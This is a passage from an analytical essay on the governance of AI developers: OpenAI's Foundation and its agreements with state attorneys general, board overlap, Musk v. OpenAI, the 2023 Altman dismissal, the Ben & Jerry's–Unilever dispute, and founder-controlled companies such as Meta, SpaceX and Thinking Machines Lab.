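- **Notice.** The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move out of the state. California may hire experts to review the matter at the Foundation's expense.

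If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines, so the state would presumably ask a judge to order compliance. The notice period gives officials three weeks to study a transaction and seek a court order, but they cannot veto it themselves. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

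The attorneys general can also use ordinary charity law against the Foundation's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if those directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This partly fills a gap in benefit corporation law, under which only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance profit and purpose. But this check works through the Foundation, so it is limited by the Foundation's own powers.

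California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. They could presumably also rewrite it without a public vote. This may matter soon, because Altman said in 2025 that a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if the structure made it hard to list at a good price. An attorney general who refused might be accused of driving away a large employer, and the agreement describes at length the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California.

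### Nine directors on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. The overlap also means that most of the Foundation's directors know the business well. But the Foundation's main sanction is to dismiss company directors, and a majority of its board is six. Even if both of the non-overlapping directors wanted to replace the whole company board, at least four of the other nine would have to vote to remove themselves.

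As Foundation directors, the nine must serve the mission, but as company directors they must balance it against investors' interests on everything except safety and security. Each year, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train them on the difference. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

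Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but he can't vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they are given. He therefore has much of the information a company director has, but doesn't owe investors the duty a director does.

The attorneys general required a second director of this kind within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, and the Foundation says that in that role he will recuse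 himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The timing makes that plausible, but he can still challenge the company's technical evidence in a way that few professional directors could. Anthropic's Trust currently has nobody with his background.

Some of the other directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI presents as customers on its website. Bret Taylor chairs both boards and runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. *OpenAI Report Card* also says that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. These ties give several directors a further reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, though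 they don't prove that any director acted improperly.

### The coalition's objections and the answers

The Not For Private Gain coalition first opposed any end to nonprofit control. After OpenAI reversed its plan in May 2025, the coalition turned to what "control" would mean. In its second letter, it pointed out that a stockholder who elects directors cannot manage a company, and that the nonprofit would lose its direct authority over the business. It asked for a charter that put the mission first and for the nonprofit to have the power to fire both directors and executives.

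The attorneys general obtained the safety and security rule and a power to remove directors, but no express power to fire executives. Jennings said the outcome "requires primacy for safety and security". The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. The coalition agreed that the result was much better than the original plan, but still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission, mainly because the nonprofit had given up the profit caps and its right to govern AGI.

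OpenAI answered that the profit caps suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort" but not one with many strong competitors. That explains why investors would prefer a company without caps, but not why the public should give up its claim to extraordinary profits if one company does pull far ahead. OpenAI also rejected a separate petition from nonprofits and labour leaders, accusing them in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

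Some critics thought the fight over formal control overlooked how OpenAI operated in practice. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman and soon had to take him back. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit has always governed the business. The two delays Kolter described support OpenAI's claim, but they are little evidence of who controls decisions outside safety.

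A newer objection concerns the Foundation's financial incentives. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, and gave about $41 million in grants that year. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its equity alone, or 34 times its grants for the year. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition fears that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. Directors don't personally receive the Foundation's gains, but they could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

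By September 2026 the coalition worried mainly that the Foundation lacked the capacity to oversee the company. It could find no staff dedicated to that work, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor had testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", but he was answering a question about safety research, so the remark is weaker evidence than the coalition suggests. The staffing problem is more serious, because part-time directors can't follow the work of thousands of engineers without help. The Foundation could fix this by using its contractual right to receive staff and services free of charge.

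### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken his donations for a charity and turned the charity into a business that enriched them. The claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust (the misuse of property given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. His lawyer compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

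OpenAI replied that Musk had given the money without conditions specific enough to create a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* recounts that OpenAI's lawyers also noted that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion. They said OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with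 OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal might be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it or whether anyone enriched himself unjustly. Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality". He was right that it did not clear OpenAI, but it did not support his accusations either. The finding depended on what one donor knew and when, so it doesn't settle whether an attorney general could still bring a case. Musk owned a competing AI company and had reasons to sue that an attorney general would not share.

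### The Foundation and Anthropic's Trust compared

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act? | The Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee | The trustees, through the directors they elect |
| On which decisions? | All company directors; six kinds of corporate change; safety and security, including releases | Four of seven directors; advice on other matters |
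| With what information? | Two observers at company board meetings, and a contractual right to staff and research | Notice of certain major steps; by one employee's account, safety reports before releases |
| At what cost to themselves? | Nine of eleven also serve on the company's board, and the Foundation loses money if the company does | A fee for their time and no stock |
| Who can remove them? | Chiefly their fellow directors, under the supervision of two attorneys general | Their fellow trustees; founders and employees together can apparently overrule them |

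The difference in power is clearest when a release has to be stopped quickly. OpenAI's committee can halt it directly, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against it.

Anthropic's trustees have less to lose by objecting, because none of them sits on the company's board and the Trust gets nothing from a higher share price. OpenAI has given the stronger power to its Foundation, but most of the Foundation's directors also run the company they oversee. Kolter and Christiano reduce that problem on the committee, but they have only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

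OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust differ most in how others can overrule them. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI's structure gives investors too little power over the Foundation, because they cannot end its control even if its directors badly damage the company. They prefer Anthropic's design because trustees who know they can be overruled are less likely to go too far. Their argument is mainly about protecting investors and avoiding reckless intervention. For outsiders who fear that the Foundation or the Trust will do too little, OpenAI's structure has the clear advantage that a public official can take the Foundation to court. Anthropic's trust agreement gives the right of enforcement to the company and its stockholders.

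## What happened when directors put the mission ahead of investors

Fried and Reiter know of only two companies where self-appointed mission guardians openly defied investors, and in both the guardians lost. At OpenAI in November 2023, the guardians had almost complete legal control of the business but gave way within five days. At Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, directors with much narrower powers fought the parent company, Unilever, for more than four years.

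### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors still ran OpenAI's commercial arm. OpenAI had warned investors in writing that they might never see a return and would be wise to treat their money as given "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft held 49% of the commercial arm and had committed up to $13 billion, but it elected no directors.

The board had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, an executive who also chaired the board, worked closely together. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the research institute RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. At noon on Friday 17 November, those four told Altman by video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive,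 and Brockman resigned in protest. Their public statement gave no examples to support its accusation that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and had made it harder for the board to do its job.

Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes in advance. It publicly promised to work with Murati but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Legally, the director had a point, because the board's duty was to the mission, not the company's survival.

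On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and it assured every OpenAI employee of a job. On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

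Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Before the crisis, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to outside investors. Thrive completed the purchase in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, about 2.8 times its $29 billion valuation a year earlier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that during the crisis investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing the shares at zero.

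The board gave in overnight on 21–22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, joined by two new directors. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings but gave it up in 2024 because of competition concerns. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. They also could not easily replace Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman had told an interviewer that without Microsoft's servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". The directors also seem to have prepared poorly for the reaction. Sutskever testified that he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's offer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he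 spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

### Whether the dispute was about safety or honesty

According to Stokel-Walker, an outside review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. Early news reports had described a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. OpenAI announced the review's finding itself, along with the news that Altman and Brockman would continue to lead the company, so it had an interest in the result.

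Testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit mostly supports the review. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

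Altman denied this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he called himself honest and trustworthy, blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury did not have to decide who was right, because it rejected Musk's claims as filed too late. Some of the witnesses against Altman had reasons to resent him, and Sutskever and Murati now run rival companies. But Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose a great deal by damaging it.

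Safety and honesty are hard to separate in this case. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without telling the board beforehand, according to reporting that Fried and Reiter cite. Directors who hear about a product only after its release cannot judge whether it is safe. Sutskever also connected the two in court when he testified, according to Reuters, that Altman's behavior did not help OpenAI reach any "grand goal", such as building AGI safely. The board may therefore have believed that it could not protect the mission while Altman was in charge, even if it had no objection to any particular model.

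The testimony also showed that, after dismissing Altman, the directors met Anthropic to discuss a proposal to merge the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea. He said he had signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction, which is a different reason from believing that the board had been wrong about Altman.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

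Unilever, a food and household goods multinational, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed to give the ice cream maker an eleven-seat board and fill only two of the seats itself. The other nine belonged to independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could ask for one of them to be removed.

The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the "essential integrity" of its brand, and they could block uses of the trademark. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff. The agreement gave both groups authority over the same business and left them to argue about where each one's authority ended.

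Unilever and the independent directors argued in private for two decades, and the directors sometimes won. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would betray the social mission, and by the board's account, Unilever dropped the plan.

The public conflict concerned sales in territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive included a promise in the announcement, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board publicly disowned the promise. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers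 because of where they are, so leaving the settlements would probably have meant leaving Israel entirely.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end. The settlement gave him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. The directors sued Unilever in July, after the transfer was complete, and settled in December. In November 2024 they sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the December settlement and of blocking their public statements about Israel.

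Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands from the group, and in December 2025 they became The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent limited directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the parent's two appointees were left. The former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If they fail, the parent will have found a way to remove directors whom the 2000 agreement was supposed to protect.

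### What the dispute cost Unilever

As Fried and Reiter write, Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, but the dispute did not necessarily cause most of the loss.

It clearly led to some costs for Unilever, which faced lawsuits in two countries and an investigation by Israel's competition authority. Under the 2022 settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. These promises total at least $25 million, though Unilever would receive almonds for some of the money.

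The dispute also led American states to sell Unilever securities. More than 30 states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. New York's pension fund decided to sell $111 million of stock. Fried and Reiter also name Florida, Texas, Illinois, Colorado and Arizona, while Gioino adds New Jersey and puts the total at almost $1 billion. Unilever loses no cash when one investor sells its shares to another. Such sales hurt the company only if they lower the share price or make it harder to raise money, and $1 billion was less than 1% of its market value of about $150 billion.

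The much larger losses came from falls in the share price that had several possible causes. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of value within a few days in July 2021, but in the same week it published disappointing results and warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its profit margins. Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. That period extends to January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK.

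Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. The failed GSK bid also helps explain why, as does the arrival on the board of Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into poorly performing companies. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, so the ice cream dispute may have played a part, but it was one complaint among several. It is also unclear whether the dispute contributed to Unilever's separation of its ice cream business, which included Magnum, a bigger brand than Ben & Jerry's. Unilever described the separation as an attempt to regain shareholders' confidence.

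The losses that can confidently be traced to the dispute are therefore tens of millions of dollars, plus legal fees. The dispute may well have cost shareholders much more, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes.

### The argument for a termination power

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much, while accepting critics' usual worry that they will do too little. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it has no agreed measure of how much managers have benefited humanity. Guardians therefore have no boss who can dismiss them and no reward for doing the job well. They may harm investors and still bring about the opposite of what they wanted, a result Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the sales continued permanently. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left.

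Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a power for a large majority of stockholders to end the guardians' authority, like the one in Anthropic's design. They expect it to work mainly as a threat, so that guardians push for the mission but stop short of provoking a revolt. They doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger, partly because investors would fear public anger or government intervention. They think investors would be more likely to use it against guardians who were widely seen as unreasonable.

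Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes, so he may not be entirely neutral. He and Reiter also concede that a termination power makes guardians more likely to do too little.

Two crises are not much evidence. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about twenty years before its public breakdown, and the factory dispute suggests that it sometimes worked as intended. Its directors had only a narrow veto, while OpenAI's controlled an entire company, so the same lesson may not apply to both. OpenAI's investors could have lost everything that weekend, but three months later Thrive was buying shares at nearly three times the previous year's valuation.

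If the directors dismissed Altman because he misled them, as they said, an ordinary board might have done the same. Fried and Reiter answer that the results were bad whatever the motive, and they doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused such a crisis. That is plausible, since such directors would almost certainly have spoken to Microsoft first. But this is a criticism of how the board carried out the dismissal. It does not show that the directors were wrong to want a chief executive they could trust, or that they sacrificed profit for the mission.

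It is also hard to say whether OpenAI became less safe as a result. The company lost people who cared about safety, but nobody knows what it would be like if the directors had done nothing. The evidence of failure is stronger for Ben & Jerry's, because its own directors said in court that Unilever's deal with Zinger had damaged the brand they were supposed to protect.

The most serious objection is that investors could use a termination power to remove guardians who are doing their job well. In 99 cases out of 100, the earlier hypothetical release would enrich investors and do no harm. Guardians who blocked it would therefore look unreasonable to most investors, even though the 1% chance of catastrophe made blocking it right. Fried and Reiter's reassurance works for a danger that everyone can see, but an AI developer needs guardians most when the danger is uncertain and the profit is assured.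 If investors can remove the guardians at that point, the guardians can block only actions that investors don't strongly want.

Taking away the termination power does not solve this problem. OpenAI's investors had no such power in 2023, and the guardians still lost. A formal vote with a high threshold might give guardians more time to explain themselves than a threat of mass resignation does. But employees who have a vote can still threaten to resign, so a termination power gives a guardian's opponents another way to apply pressure. At Anthropic, the founders and employees now appear to hold that power together, so the people who could vote the trustees out are also the people whose departure would hurt the company most.

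### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and a bidder who plans to scrap its pollution controls offers $55. Someone with 100 shares gains $500 by selling. Refusing would almost certainly not stop the takeover, because 100 shares are a tiny part of the total. Even stockholders who dislike pollution may therefore sell. The directors can foresee this, so they scrap the controls themselves to keep the bidder away.

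*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against this kind of pressure from stockholders but neglected a greater threat from "superstakeholders." These are employees and suppliers who own part of a company and also provide something it cannot do without. An ordinary stockholder can sell shares or complain, but an engineer who is hard to replace can leave, and a cloud provider can withhold computing power.

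Paying people in shares also changes what they want. Salaried employees usually prefer a stable company because a failed gamble may cost them their jobs, but employees with shares gain a great deal if the gamble succeeds, and skilled AI engineers can easily find other work if it fails. Start-ups pay in shares because they have too little cash to compete for scarce talent and computing power. In this account, a company's need for people and capital gradually makes it focus more on profit, even if its directors never change their minds about the mission.

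The events at OpenAI fit this argument well. The employees who signed the letter held valuable shares, and the company that offered them other jobs was both OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). OpenAI also played recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. If that is a fair account of McCauley's view, even a director who voted to dismiss Altman accepted that the mission depended on investors' money.

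But financial interest does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever had a very large stake and still helped start the process that led to Altman's dismissal. Other employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty, because their colleagues had, or because the board had given them no convincing explanation. The chapter describes its account of what happened as speculation.

The chapter suggests several remedies. A company could give employees shares whose number depends on its safety record, usually measured over three years. An independent body, perhaps one like Anthropic's Trust, would have to do the measuring, and a three-year scheme would miss harm that appeared a decade later. A company could also raise cash by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. It could then pay staff and suppliers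 in cash instead of shares. Finding enough investors who will accept such terms would be difficult, and AI developers need far more money than most mission-led businesses. The chapter concludes that people who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

### What each account predicts

In both accounts, guardians will often do too little, but the accounts differ on whether guardians are likely to do something drastic and on who will stop them.

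| | Fried and Reiter | Amoral drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger | Guardians may do too little, or act drastically and harm both investors and the mission | Guardians give way to staff and suppliers who own shares |
| OpenAI | Another crisis is unlikely soon, but the risk grows over decades as directors and circumstances change | The company keeps moving towards profit, whatever powers its nonprofit has on paper |
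| Anthropic | The trustees have some influence but back down before provoking a revolt | Employees and cloud suppliers exert the same pull, despite the Trust |
| Other companies | Few will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove | New voting rules will fail unless companies also change how they pay staff and suppliers |
| What would count against it | Guardians whom investors cannot remove block something profitable, and the company and its mission both do well | Employees with valuable shares support guardians who stop a profitable release |

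Events since 2023 do not clearly favour either account. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, apparently without resistance, count slightly against amoral drift, but nobody outside the company knows how much money they cost. On the other side, Anthropic used to promise to pause work on a model it considered dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter attribute that change to competition. It looks like drift, though the pressure came from rivals and not necessarily from staff or suppliers.

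Sutskever and Murati both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and Gioino notes that neither gave mission guardians power over investors. Fried and Reiter would expect this from founders who had seen the 2023 crisis from the inside. The drift account can explain it just as well, because new companies need capital and investors prefer fewer restrictions.

A better test of employees' support would be for an oversight body to block a profitable release and tell the staff exactly why. OpenAI's directors never made such a case to their employees, so we can't tell from the 700 signatures how many would have accepted a costly delay if they had understood the reason.

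## AI developers controlled by founders or a parent company

Most large AI developers have no mission guardian. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, one or two founders hold most of the votes, and other stockholders cannot outvote them. Special voting shares for founders are also becoming more common. Of all the companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to Lichtenberg. (Anthropic's founders have such a share too, alongside the Trust.)

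### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has 60.8% of the shareholder votes, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement*. He owns only about 13.5% of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each. As a controlled company, Meta doesn't need a majority of independent directors, but it has chosen to have one. Those directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but every seat comes up for election each year, so he could then replace all of them and get his job back.

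Privacy is a partial exception. A US Federal Trade Commission order sets extra requirements for members of the Meta board committee that oversees privacy, and lets only the company's independent nominating committee recommend adding or removing them. The privacy committee also oversees legal compliance for generative AI.

Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin can control Alphabet, Google's parent company, by voting together. Alphabet (2026) reported that they had 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April, or 52.7% combined. If they disagreed, other stockholders would decide the result. Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

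### SpaceX, and how xAI gave up its benefit status

SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and went public in June. Musk has about 82% of the votes and is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, only holders of Class B stock can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of that stock. SpaceX's directors therefore lack even the temporary power over their chief executive that Meta's directors have. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, calling the provision "not common".

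Other SpaceX investors need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue or put a question to a vote. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock can be enough to sue the directors over the balancing duty. Anyone making a proposal at SpaceX must also seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes, which means asking Musk, since everyone else has only about 18%. Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters found that the company also requires arbitration. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager, told them that the rules close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

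xAI used to have a public purpose in its charter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, gives the history. Musk's company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business and became a benefit corporation in April, with the aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it dropped that status without announcing the change. Six months later it joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission, and told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It repeated this in May 2025. The change became public that August.

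The false description may have been a lawyer's mistake, and nobody has shown why xAI changed its status. Losing that status probably made little difference to what the directors could do, because the duty is so hard to enforce. But it also freed xAI from Nevada's requirement that benefit corporations report on their public benefit every year. OpenAI could not drop its mission as quietly, because its Foundation must approve the change and notify California first.

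### Two companies founded by people who left OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to do this by selling nothing for years rather than by giving an outside body power over its investors. Sutskever became chief executive in 2025 after a co-founder left. The company has disclosed little about its voting rights, so outsiders can't tell whether investors could remove him.

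Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive during the 2023 crisis, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms of a $2 billion investment gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined. If Altman had held the same power on OpenAI's six-member board in 2023, he would have had six of eleven votes, enough to defeat the four directors who dismissed him.

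The founding team's shares also reportedly carry 100 times the usual votes, though the company declined to comment. Nnamdi Okike, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2025) that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board". Several important employees still left Murati's company and returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

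### Alibaba's partners

Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, has a structure similar to Anthropic's. According to the group's annual reports, a body called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. Existing partners elect new partners. Stockholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partners can appoint somebody else until the next annual meeting. Changing these rights requires 95% of the votes cast at a stockholders' meeting.

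But Alibaba's partners are mostly senior managers who must own Alibaba stock and whose role is to preserve the company's culture, while Anthropic's trustees are outsiders who are not allowed to own Anthropic stock. A self-selecting body with a majority of the board can therefore protect managers from investors as easily as it can protect the public from managers and investors.

The Chinese state is a much stronger check on Alibaba than its stockholders are. In November 2020 regulators stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before its shares were due to start trading.

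### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders sold their London company to Google in 2014, on the condition that Google set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had spent years after the sale trying to regain some independence. In 2017 they told staff that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a phrase with no legal meaning.

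In negotiations with Alphabet, DeepMind's founders asked for a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and that charities often use. Alphabet would have kept paying for the research and received an exclusive licence to the results, but it could not have used them for weapons or surveillance. The founders argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology.

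Google ended the talks in 2021. It had little reason to agree, since the founders had given up their bargaining power when they sold it the company, and they were now asking it to pay for DeepMind's large losses without controlling the work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The Future of Life Institute still finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

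### Google's ethics council and Meta's Oversight Board

Google announced an eight-member council of outside advisers on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and abolished it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member had already resigned. The council was due to meet four times that year and could only have given advice, so its closure removed little oversight. The episode shows how weak such a body is when the company chooses every member and can close it at will.

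Meta gave its Oversight Board much better protection. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and decides whether Facebook and Instagram should remove or restore particular posts. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so managers cannot take the money back when they dislike a ruling. The company paid in $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. It has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

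However, the board's recommendations on general policy do not bind Meta. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure, but could not reverse the changes. The board has ruled on AI-generated videos that people posted, but it has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model. Meta has shown that a company can fund independent judges without controlling them, but it has let them decide only matters of little consequence to the company.

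### The case for leaving one person in charge

A founder with a majority of the votes can act fast. If Zuckerberg decided that a model was too dangerous, he could cancel its release without persuading a committee, and no investor could overrule him. Responsibility is also clear, because everybody knows who decides at a company like SpaceX, whereas trustees, directors and a safety committee might blame each other after an accident.

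Founders are also free to focus on the long term, as Meta's managers argued when they opposed a proposal for one vote per share, according to Boardroom Alpha, which analyses company filings. Zuckerberg used that freedom to keep spending heavily on the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner publicly urged him to limit this spending to $5 billion a year. Meta cut 11,000 jobs the next month, but the division responsible for the metaverse still lost about $16 billion in 2023. A founder could use the same freedom to pay for a long safety delay, but protection from investors helps the public only if the founder is more cautious than they are.

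### The case against

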